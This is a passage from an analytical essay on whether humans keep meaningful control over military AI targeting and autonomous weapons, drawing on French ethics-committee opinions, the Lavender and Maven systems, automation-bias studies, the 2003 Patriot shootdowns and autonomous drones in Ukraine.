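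If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were wrongly marked. The sources also said that early in the war the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant. People set that limit, and better software would not have changed it.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal requirements. In both accounts, software helped to organise information about possible targets, but they differ on how much the analysts added, which outsiders cannot check without the army's records. The Associated Press reported another sort of error in February 2025. An Israeli intelligence officer said that translation software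 had confused two meanings of an Arabic word, "payment" and "the grip of a grenade launcher". Reviewers missed the mistake at first, and it could have put people who were only discussing money on target lists.

The United States has been more open about Maven. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped find targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. She said a person checked every step involving AI. The command had also tried software that recommended an order of attack and the best weapon, but the software often did worse than people.

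Bloomberg reported that in exercises by the army's 18th Airborne Corps, a targeting officer could approve up to 80 targets in an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At that rate, the officer has 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Soldiers recognised tanks in imagery correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in snow. These figures are from early 2024 and the software has probably improved, but officers also have less reason to check a better program. Research by Georgetown University on the same exercises found that a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the work of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

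Use of Maven spread in 2025. In March, NATO bought a version for its own command, so the software is now part of the alliance's targeting process. In May, the Pentagon raised the ceiling of its main Maven contract to about $1.3 billion.

An exception for fully autonomous weapons, like the one Anthropic wanted from the Pentagon, does not cover a model that ranks targets for an officer to approve.

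### What the French committee added in 2025

The ethics committee's later *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* lists intelligence and targeting among the uses of military AI, such as software that picks out objects of interest in satellite images or improves estimates of collateral damage. It describes one category as aid to targeting "or even targeting", and uses similar wording for decisions in combat, so the committee evidently expects some programs to do more than advise.

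The committee wants lawyers to review AI throughout its life, especially when it helps to identify or classify targets or to open fire. It says only people should decide whether to accept a risk. Commanders are entitled to doubt a program's results and decide differently, and when they are unsure they should check what they need to, if possible. Training should keep users from following the program's suggestions uncritically. The ministry should record errors and define the responsibilities of everyone involved, including the programmers and the people who label the data.

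These rules fill part of the gap. An officer who rejected a target because the evidence looked weak could cite the opinion. But it sets no maximum error rate, no minimum time for checking a target and no limit on how many targets an officer may approve in an hour. A French unit could follow it and still work at the pace of the American exercises. The committee also reasons that AI is not a weapon in itself, so no treaty could ban it as one, although some ways of using it could be unlawful.

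In one passage that conflicts with the rest of its text, the committee wants decision aids to be robust enough to offer reliable "reflex solutions" when a commander is mentally overloaded. This makes sense when a ship is under missile attack. But when the program proposes people or buildings to bomb, an overloaded commander is least able to exercise the doubt that the committee wants to protect.

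### Does distributed control support the French line?

The targeting cycle supports part of the distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons. In case B, phases 1 to 4 limit the munition to one model of tank, in one valley, for forty minutes. As long as the munition stays within those limits, its strikes can be traced to people who considered that place and that kind of target. If it widens its own search, it may strike where nobody considered the risk to civilians. This is a better reason for the framework condition than obedience alone, because it links the commander's limits to the protection of people on the ground.

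The argument becomes much weaker when "control" is defined too broadly. A contribution published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes human control as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war. Every organised army has such structures, including armies that use them badly, so their existence proves little about human control over a particular strike.

The Modern War Institute describes a hypothetical case in which a drone prompts its operator to approve an attack on a vehicle. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires, with one second left, and kills six noncombatants. The article argues that asking whether the operator had control is the wrong question. This is partly right, because somebody must have allowed the drone to fire without the operator's answer. But an investigator would then have to find that person and ask why they allowed it. If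 each participant can blame someone else in the chain, distributed control becomes an excuse. Ekelhof acknowledges that spreading decisions across people and software could leave nobody accountable.

A long chain of approvals also protects civilians only if the people in it check different things. Suppose a program wrongly marks 100 people as targets, and three officers must each approve every name. If each officer uses separate evidence and catches half of the remaining errors, 12 or 13 people stay on the list by mistake. If all three read the same summary from the program, the second and third may notice nothing that the first missed, which would leave 50 people on the list even though the formal procedure is the same.

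The French line is based on what the weapon can do in phase 5, so it does not measure any of this. Ekelhof cites research on American drone strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan which found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the whole process, including planning and training, and not just on the aircraft. A ban on weapons that can exceed their limits is still worth having, but a weapon can stay within its limits even when those limits are based on bad information.

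Cases B and C can also occur together. A program might recommend the valley, the model of tank and the forty minutes, and a commander might accept after twenty seconds because three earlier recommendations were good. The munition would have fixed limits and a human would have ordered the attack, and an inspector who took the munition apart would place it in the permitted class. But the French definition also requires the commander to have assessed the situation, and the inspector could not tell from the munition whether the commander had done so.

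## Does a person who approves or supervises an attack control it?

A person who approves attacks controls them only if they would usually refuse the wrong ones. A person who supervises a weapon controls it only if they would notice a mistake and stop it in time. Neither the French definition nor the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" take these abilities into account. Evidence on how well people do these things is mixed. In recent experiments, soldiers tended to distrust targeting software, but in Iraq in 2003, American missile crews trusted theirs too much and killed three airmen on their own side.

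Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice from a machine, for instance by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a troop carrier. They make an error of omission when they miss something, such as a family entering a building, because the machine did not point it out.

A complacent supervisor has stopped watching the machine closely, usually because it has worked well so far. Automation bias also affects people who are paying attention but give the machine's output too much weight. Trust in a machine can be justified, however. If a program recognises tanks better than an officer does, the officer should usually follow it. This becomes a bias only when the officer neglects evidence that would have exposed a mistake. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which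 researchers call algorithm aversion.

### What soldiers did in experiments

The largest recent military experiments come from Israel. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, and two colleagues tested a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel (*Black Box Warfare*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap closed when the researchers gave them more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but that this is a single study with clear limitations.

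The result counts against the common assumption that soldiers defer to software simply because it is software. It is weaker evidence about control, because the experiments compared trust in two sources and did not test whether participants could spot a bad target. Officers who approved 70 per cent of the strikes proposed by human analysts and 60 per cent of those proposed by software would show algorithm aversion, even if a quarter of the approved targets were wrong. A reader who commented on Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, also wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew they were being watched. That could explain part of the contrast with the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza.

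Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured mistakes more directly. In May 2025 the researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

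The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful participant could see enough to work out the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the program's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Only about half of the advice was wrong, so the rate was roughly twice as high in rounds where the program erred. The researchers estimated that rate at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, skill in the practice rounds and knowledge of AI.

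The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. The cadets' figure is doubtful because the analysis includes 516 of their roughly 520 easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to count rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice and needed no change. The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the advice.

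The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be than to whether it was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser was thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, and the researchers treat it as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice described as tested was wrong as often as the rest. If an army tells its officers that an unreliable program is proven, they will make mistakes by trusting it in the same way.

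*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment in which labels like those that object-recognition software adds to video had no statistically significant effect on whether people chose correctly when to shoot. The participants, 81 officer cadets, played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a stranger, who might be holding a gun or only a phone or camera. Some clips carried labels, and some of the labels were wrong. The researchers had warned the cadets about this, which may be why they relied on what they could see for themselves. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect because it had only 81 participants.

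The cadets in both studies could check the machine against a picture in front of them. An officer in case C often cannot, because the software has already selected and summarised the evidence. The West Point study also leaves out errors of omission, since participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. That is a serious gap for anyone who relies on people "on the loop", because a supervisor's main job is to notice mistakes the machine has not reported.

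### Students, online volunteers and trained crews

The civilians in the West Point comparison came from an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. They found that automation bias follows a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who knew a little about AI were more likely to trust it too much, while those who knew more had trust closer to what the program deserved.

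In laboratory experiments, however, people have often deferred to unreliable machines. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, and gave some a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Students with the aid missed events it did not mention, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. They did worse at monitoring than students without the aid. In 2024 Holbrook and colleagues asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, and had a robot disagree with them at random. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgment in most cases.

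It is hard to know how much of this applies to a missile crew. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts doing tasks that suited their work. Five of the nine gave unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, to people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Workers there earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to check a machine's advice.

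But in a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias among experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. They also found that complacency appears mainly under heavy workload, when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Time pressure adds to the problem by leaving no chance to consult a second source.

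A system's good record can also make the people supervising it less careful. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, Lyell and Coiera reported that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has just seen 200 sound recommendations has little reason to look hard for a fault in the next one.

Studies of students and online participants can therefore show that a bias exists and which conditions strengthen it, but not how often an army's own crews will err. Crews have training and a personal stake in the result, which should help them. They may also be exhausted and frightened, with superiors who want quick results, and a 12-minute survey reproduces none of these conditions.

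### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks threats, and the crew decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for combat. But in at least some of the shootdowns in Iraq, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person "in the loop" confirmed the attack.

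Early on 23 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to a base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As one began its descent, the screen of an American Patriot battery showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired, killing the jet's pilot and navigator.

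The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), named a long list of contributory factors. The most important for human control were:

- The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because the programmers had based them on missiles available worldwide and not on those Iraq was known to have. A descending Tornado met them.
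- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
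- The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training dealt with generic threats and not with recognising false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the misclassification and the Tornado's destruction. The inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously", by which it meant without a direct link to headquarters, not under a machine's control.

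US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and its investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Two more accidents followed within two weeks. An American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted his aircraft, assumed that the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery. Press accounts collected by the AI Incident Database say that Patriot screens also sometimes showed incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist. CBS News reported that on 2 April a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military investigation traced the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries.

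Patriot had worked very well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. But it described the operating protocol as largely automatic and said that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the nine missile engagements took place among some 41,000 coalition flights.

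Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one flight in 10,000. Over the whole war it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. With the same error rate, its warnings would deserve nearly complete trust in a war with thousands of missiles and few friendly aircraft. A crew cannot judge how far to trust a warning without knowing what else is in the sky, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had little means of finding out.

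Automation bias may not be the best name for what happened, then. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no evidence that the aircraft was friendly, so there was little for them to dismiss. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) blames accidents like these on the way armed forces buy and develop software. In an earlier Patriot failure, specialists knew that the computer lost precision when it ran for a long time, and they had written a fix. They gave the fix low priority because they did not expect operators to leave the computer running for so long. On this account, putting a person in the loop does little to correct mistakes that others made years before.

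On either explanation, the battery applied preset criteria, a crew decided to fire, and nobody broke the rules of engagement. A weapon like this would fall on the permitted side of the French line, and it stayed within its limits when it killed two allies. The fault lay in those limits and in how little the crew could do to question them.

### Patriot and Aegis

Like Patriot, the US Navy's Aegis system can identify threats and launch missiles without a human order. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares how the Army and Navy use the two systems. The Army wrote its doctrine around Patriot's automatic mode and trained crews largely through rote drills. The Navy has several qualified officers and sailors identify a radar contact, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns crews that their IFF equipment may be faulty and tells them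 to send other aircraft to look at a contact that does not answer, or to assume it is an enemy if time is short.

The Navy's approach did not prevent a worse disaster. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off and flew towards it. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship shot down the airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Ding attributes this accident, too, partly to how the Navy developed its software, so the crew's disregard of correct information may not fully explain it.

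These accidents suggest that doctrine and training affect the kind of mistake a crew is likely to make, though a few accidents in different wars cannot show which service has the better system. The Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification from the computer, while the Vincennes crew overrode correct data with its own wrong judgment. One researcher quoted in the comparison concluded that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, a fully automated one. If that is right, nobody can tell how autonomous a weapon is in practice by examining the weapon alone.

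### The same class with different error rates

The numbers in this example are invented. A program proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and an officer must approve each one before an aircrew attacks it.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets proposed | Wrong targets caught | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Hurried | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Less watchful, with better software | 4 | 1 | 3 |

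Every row formally has a person in the loop for each strike. If the officers were approving targets for a partially autonomous weapon instead, its French class would also be the same in every row. But the careful officer prevents nine wrong strikes, while the one who approves everything prevents none and has only a formal role.

The last row shows what can happen when the software improves. It makes 4 mistakes instead of 10, but the officer has grown used to its being right and catches only one of them. That leaves three wrong strikes, fewer than the hurried officer allowed with the old software but more than the careful one did. An army that looks only at the software's accuracy would expect better results than it gets.

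The table leaves out the good targets that an officer rejects by mistake. Suppose the careful officer rejects 30 of the 90 good targets to be safe. The commander sees those lost opportunities every day, but may learn about a wrong strike weeks later or never. In most wars this will put pressure on officers to approve targets faster, even when nobody intends to lower the standard.

Software can also greatly increase the number of targets proposed for attack. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a program that could generate 50 a day. If reviewers are equally careful in both cases and let through one wrong strike for every hundred proposals, the human process leads to one wrong strike a year and the program to one every two days. Shereshevsky's main concern is that even lawful strikes could multiply. The law of war permits attacks on military targets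 but does not require them, and armies have often shown restraint partly because they could not find or attack everything.

### Could people control these systems better?

Training is the usual answer, and the West Point results give it some support. But the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways, such as having chosen an army career, so the researchers cannot show that training caused the difference in results. The type of training also matters, because a drill in which every missile on the screen is real teaches people to fire. The Patriot crews had plenty of training, but they lacked practice with false alarms and with friendly aircraft that failed to identify themselves.

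Better displays could help, but more information is not always better. In the Israeli experiments, extra detail made soldiers as willing to act on recommendations from software as on those from human analysts, but this is an improvement only if the detail also helps them recognise bad recommendations. Research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that the best designs push users to verify the output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

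One such design makes officers record their own judgment before they see the program's. The West Point experiment used this order, which may partly explain why the cadets resisted bad advice so well. Case C reverses the order, because the analyst starts from a target that the software has proposed.

Extra warnings have a poor record. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles to add more alerts for drivers who relied too much on automatic steering, and by April 2024 the US road-safety regulator was investigating whether the update had worked. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, its instruments gave the pilots so many alerts that they found it very hard to understand what was wrong. Automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in difficult conditions. Analysts who no longer search raw imagery themselves could lose practice in the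 same way.

Slower procedures are probably the most dependable remedy when a strike can be delayed. An army could adopt the minimum checking times and hourly limits that the French opinion of 2025 lacks, or require evidence from a source that the program did not use. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have also considered tighter law, such as presuming a software-assisted strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. All of these measures would make an army miss some opportunities to attack, and none would help a ship's crew that has only seconds to defend itself.

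Supporters of military AI can fairly reply that people also make terrible mistakes without machines, and that a person and a machine together may make fewer than either alone. Suppose that a program mistakes 10 of every 100 civilian vehicles for military ones, that an officer working alone mistakes 12, and that the army attacks only when both classify a vehicle as military. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about roughly one civilian vehicle in 100. But if dust or a bad camera angle misleads them both, they could both be wrong about as many as 10. As in a chain of approvals, the benefit depends on the officer and the program having separate evidence. *The AI Danger In the Making*, from HFES, an American society of human-factors specialists, cites decades of research in which automation left its overseers with a poor understanding of the system and a high workload when they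 tried to interact with it.

The ethics committee of the French Ministry of Defence recognised most of these dangers in 2021. It warned that soldiers might trust a machine's suggestions without question, or lose confidence in their ability to handle a complex situation and refuse to take over. It argued that people who remain responsible for a decision must be able to control it, and that designers should not treat them as a last resort for when the automation fails. In Guideline G4, the committee therefore calls for a systematic assessment of how a partially autonomous weapon might weaken human control, from the first research through to its use.

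The committee gave more practical advice in 2025. Its *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* recommends studying how people work with AI under realistic conditions, including with degraded equipment, and taking account of fatigue, stress and skill. Such a study might have shown what a Patriot crew would do without its communications equipment. The committee also wants soldiers to keep learning basic military skills so that they can fight when the AI is faulty or absent.

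Neither opinion specifies how good human control has to be. A weapon could do poorly in the G4 assessment and still count as partially autonomous, as long as it could not leave its mission framework. But the definition also requires a permitted weapon to have safeguards that keep commanders from giving up their duty to assess the situation. A strict reviewer could refuse a weapon by arguing that its display fails this condition because it encourages officers to approve everything.

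The reviewer would need evidence, which an army could collect fairly cheaply. Airports test their security staff by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and counting how many the staff spot. A targeting staff could be tested the same way in exercises, by hiding false targets among the real ones and keeping the usual time pressure. The share of false targets that officers caught would be a rough measure of their control. Neither French opinion requires such a measure.

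## Does the line survive jamming, speed and large numbers?

The French line between fully and partially autonomous weapons holds up well under jamming, speed and large numbers, even though these often undermine human control. A jammed drone, a missile battery under mass attack and a thousand cheap munitions can all stay within the limits a commander set, so they stay in the same French category. But the people who were supposed to approve or stop the attacks may lose the means or the time to do so. Most of the recent evidence comes from Ukraine, where the sources are often governments at war or companies that sell drones.

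### When the pilot loses the picture

On parts of the front in Ukraine, jamming blocks nearly all radio links and satellite navigation, according to Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026), in *La guerre des drones*, the summary of their Senate report. A pilot who steers an attack drone by video may lose the picture in the last few hundred metres, where the target's own jammers are strongest and hills or buildings block the signal. The usual remedy is to let software fly the last stretch:

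1. The pilot flies towards the target, finds it on the screen and marks it.
2. The software stores what the marked object looks like.
3. It compares each new camera image with the last and steers towards the object, even if the object moves.
4. If the link fails, the drone carries on and hits what the pilot marked.

A person chose this particular truck, so the ICRC would not call the drone autonomous. In cases like B, the drone finds the truck without a person marking it.

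The difference is clear in principle but can become unclear in flight. At 25 metres a second, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. In that time the marked truck may drive behind a house and a similar truck may come out on the other side. If the software locks on to the second truck, it has selected a target, although nobody designed the drone to do so.

The link can also fail before the pilot has marked a target. The drone could then return, land, destroy itself or start looking for a target on its own. Under French doctrine, it must stay within the last framework it received. If that framework left the choice of target to a pilot, the drone may not look for one itself. If it already allowed the drone to attack any tank in a valley, the drone may continue. The French line is stable in this case, because an enemy who jams the radio link can end the pilot's control but cannot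 change which side of the line the weapon is on.

### What each side has actually done

Drones routinely home in on targets that pilots chose. In June, Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) reported that pilots still flew the drones by hand while neural networks recognised objects and steered the final approach. In August, an analyst from Ukraine's 413th drone regiment described drones that finish the mission after jamming cuts the link (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026).

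Russia's Geran attack drones have a different sort of autonomy, which helps them reach a destination but does not select a target. They can navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored map images, as Murdoch (2026) reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. American Tomahawk missiles did something similar in the 1980s.

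The best-documented case of a weapon selecting its own target is also Russian. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times investigated, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what it found. An operator apparently programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software was to pick the final target, such as propane tanks. Ukrainian investigators pointed to several pieces of evidence:

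- The Molniyas they examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- The wreckage contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which are powerful enough to recognise objects.
- The computer's data was not encrypted. Experts found images of the terrain on it, and code that listed the types of target.

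The missing antennas show that nobody was steering at the end, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The code is stronger evidence, though the reporters got it through one side in the war. They photographed the computers in two other wrecks, and the article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone never reached its target because it failed to get around a nearby building. The strike is therefore good evidence that Russia sends such drones into cities, but little evidence of how well their software recognises a propane tank.

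Headlines called this drone "fully autonomous". Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, relayed the view that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That can't be literally true, because landmines also kill without a human in the loop. France would probably classify the drone as permitted if it could not change its destination or its list of targets, and if it had adequate safeguards. On this account, a person chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and the drone carried out that decision.

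Militaries have reasons besides jamming to remove the link. Three days before the fatal strike, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, warned that the new Molniyas might evade conventional drone detectors, many of which work by picking up radio signals. Distance is another reason, because without satellite links or a chain of relays, a long-range drone can attack only places whose coordinates its crew already knows. If it can find targets unaided, it can also hunt moving vehicles far behind the front. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study, gives this as the reason that Russia is deliberately moving towards full autonomy.

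Ukraine has been testing the same ability in Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) relays an account of a one-off trial from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He said quadcopters flew to the front and switched on a "Terminator" mode, meant to find and attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and the claim that the quadcopters killed them rests on that inspection. The soldiers could have died another way, and ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the story as a manufacturer's claim. A Ukrainian commander said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems.

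Other accounts are harder to classify. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), soldiers from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade describe the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. They say it can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming, but their description leaves open whether someone marks the target first. In December, Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that drones with autonomous guidance had struck Kyiv, and that some Russian designs can find and strike targets without an operator. "Guidance" may mean only steering, so this doesn't show that the drones over Kyiv chose what to hit.

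On this evidence, both armies routinely use drones that home in on a target a pilot has chosen. Weapons that find their own targets are still being tested, although Russia has run some of its tests over inhabited cities. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year.

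### Twenty-four seconds

Speed can take away a person's control even when the link works. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, approaching at 850 metres a second, about two and a half times the speed of sound. The missile will arrive in about 24 seconds. If eight arrive together, a single operator has about three seconds to consider each one.

The operator actually has less time than that. Suppose the radar and computer need four seconds to identify the incoming missiles, and the crew wants to hit each one at least five kilometres from the ship. The missiles reach that distance after 17.6 seconds. An interceptor averaging 1,000 metres a second takes five seconds to get there, so it must launch by second 12.6. That gives the operator from second 4 to second 12.6, which is less than nine seconds for all eight missiles, or roughly one second each.

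Now suppose that one of the eight objects is a friendly aircraft, and that a proper check takes five seconds, so the operator has time for only one. If nothing on the screen looks odd, the operator has a one-in-eight chance of checking the aircraft, and in automatic mode the ship would fire at it seven times out of eight. At this pace, a veto does little to prevent a mistake. If every shot needed approval instead, the operator could approve one at most, and the ship would fail to engage at least six of the seven missiles, which could sink it.

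The operator can still stop the whole system with one decision, rather than eight, if headquarters reports an airliner nearby. The display can also highlight the object that looks least like a missile, though the operator is then relying on the software again. A UN study cited by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN found that human control depends on the display, the operator's training, the difficulty of the task and the time available, not just on having a cancel button. Time alone does not guarantee control, since the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to consider one aircraft.

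Slow weapons cause the same problem if there are enough of them. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 400 seconds to cover 20 kilometres, which is enough time to examine it. If 100 come at once, one operator has four seconds for each. Adding operators helps, but an attacker can probably buy drones faster than a defender can train people. Le Gleut and colleagues write that research on defence against drones aims largely to let operators handle more threats at once without being overloaded with information. The most advanced systems already use algorithms to help recognise targets and suggest which weapon to use against each.

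France would call such a defence partially autonomous however fast the attack, even when the crew can do little more than switch it on.

### Shooting at machines

Many people who oppose autonomous attacks on humans accept automatic defence against missiles. Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* quotes António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who called machines targeting humans "a moral line that must not be crossed". A missile has no one aboard, so a correct shot kills nobody directly. It also moves as few civilian objects do, and the defender usually knows the surrounding sea or airspace. If the system waits for a person to decide, the defending crew may die.

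Most of these reasons depend on the situation, not on whether the target is called an "object". A tank is an object with people inside, and so is a descending aircraft that a computer mistakes for a missile. A rule that was lenient towards all attacks on objects would cover case B, where the munition hits a tank and probably kills its crew, but a rule limited to uncrewed objects would not.

This limit matters for the senators' argument that "lethality" loses its meaning when autonomous systems fight one another. Even interceptor drones, which the French Senate wants the armed forces to treat as a distinct type of equipment, can endanger people. Over a city, the wreck and its warhead fall on the streets below, so the commander still has to consider civilians even though neither machine carries anyone. An interceptor may also encounter a light aircraft or a crewed helicopter at the same altitude.

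The distinction between machines and people is less reliable on the ground. A robot that brought ammunition forward in the morning may carry a wounded soldier back in the afternoon, and a target profile based on its wheels and hull would match it on both trips. A munition used for defence may also target people, since the best defence against piloted drones may be to find and attack the pilots.

### One setting away

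In his National Assembly report, Pribetich calls the criterion behind the French distinction excessively formal and open to circumvention. His main objection is that once a treaty or doctrine fixed a threshold, states would have a reason to build weapons as close to it as possible while keeping the ability to switch quickly to greater autonomy. He expects them to make that switch in a war. He compares this, with reservations, to nuclear thresholds, where a country can stay within the rules while it acquires most of what it needs for a bomb.

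The worry is plausible because a software setting could remove the pilot's decision. Suppose a drone detects a vehicle, classifies it and shows the pilot a box marked "attack?". The manufacturer could add a setting that attacks if the pilot doesn't answer within five seconds, and another that attacks without asking. The camera, computer and recognition software would be the same in all three versions. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that existing equipment for long-range weapons can already do everything without an operator, so removing the person requires no new invention. An army could change this setting on thousands of drones overnight, whereas a nuclear programme that crosses its threshold needs weeks or months of further work.

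How much the objection weakens the French line depends on which threshold Pribetich means. He reads the doctrine as reserving the final decision to attack for a person, and on that reading, omitting the question puts the drone in the forbidden class. Under the ethics committee's definition, however, the drone is partially autonomous with or without the question, as long as it cannot exceed its limits, so there is nothing to circumvent. This protects the definition from the objection, but it also means that an army could remove every human approval from its attacks without any weapon changing class.

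An update that let the drone widen its own search area would take it across the committee's line. Principle P5 requires technical safeguards against this, but an army that can install a safeguard can usually remove it, and a government losing a war would be under great pressure to remove it.

The person's role can shrink even if nobody changes a setting. Pribetich also warns that supervision can erode gradually as operations speed up, until the operator's part is mostly a formality.

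### What could an inspector check?

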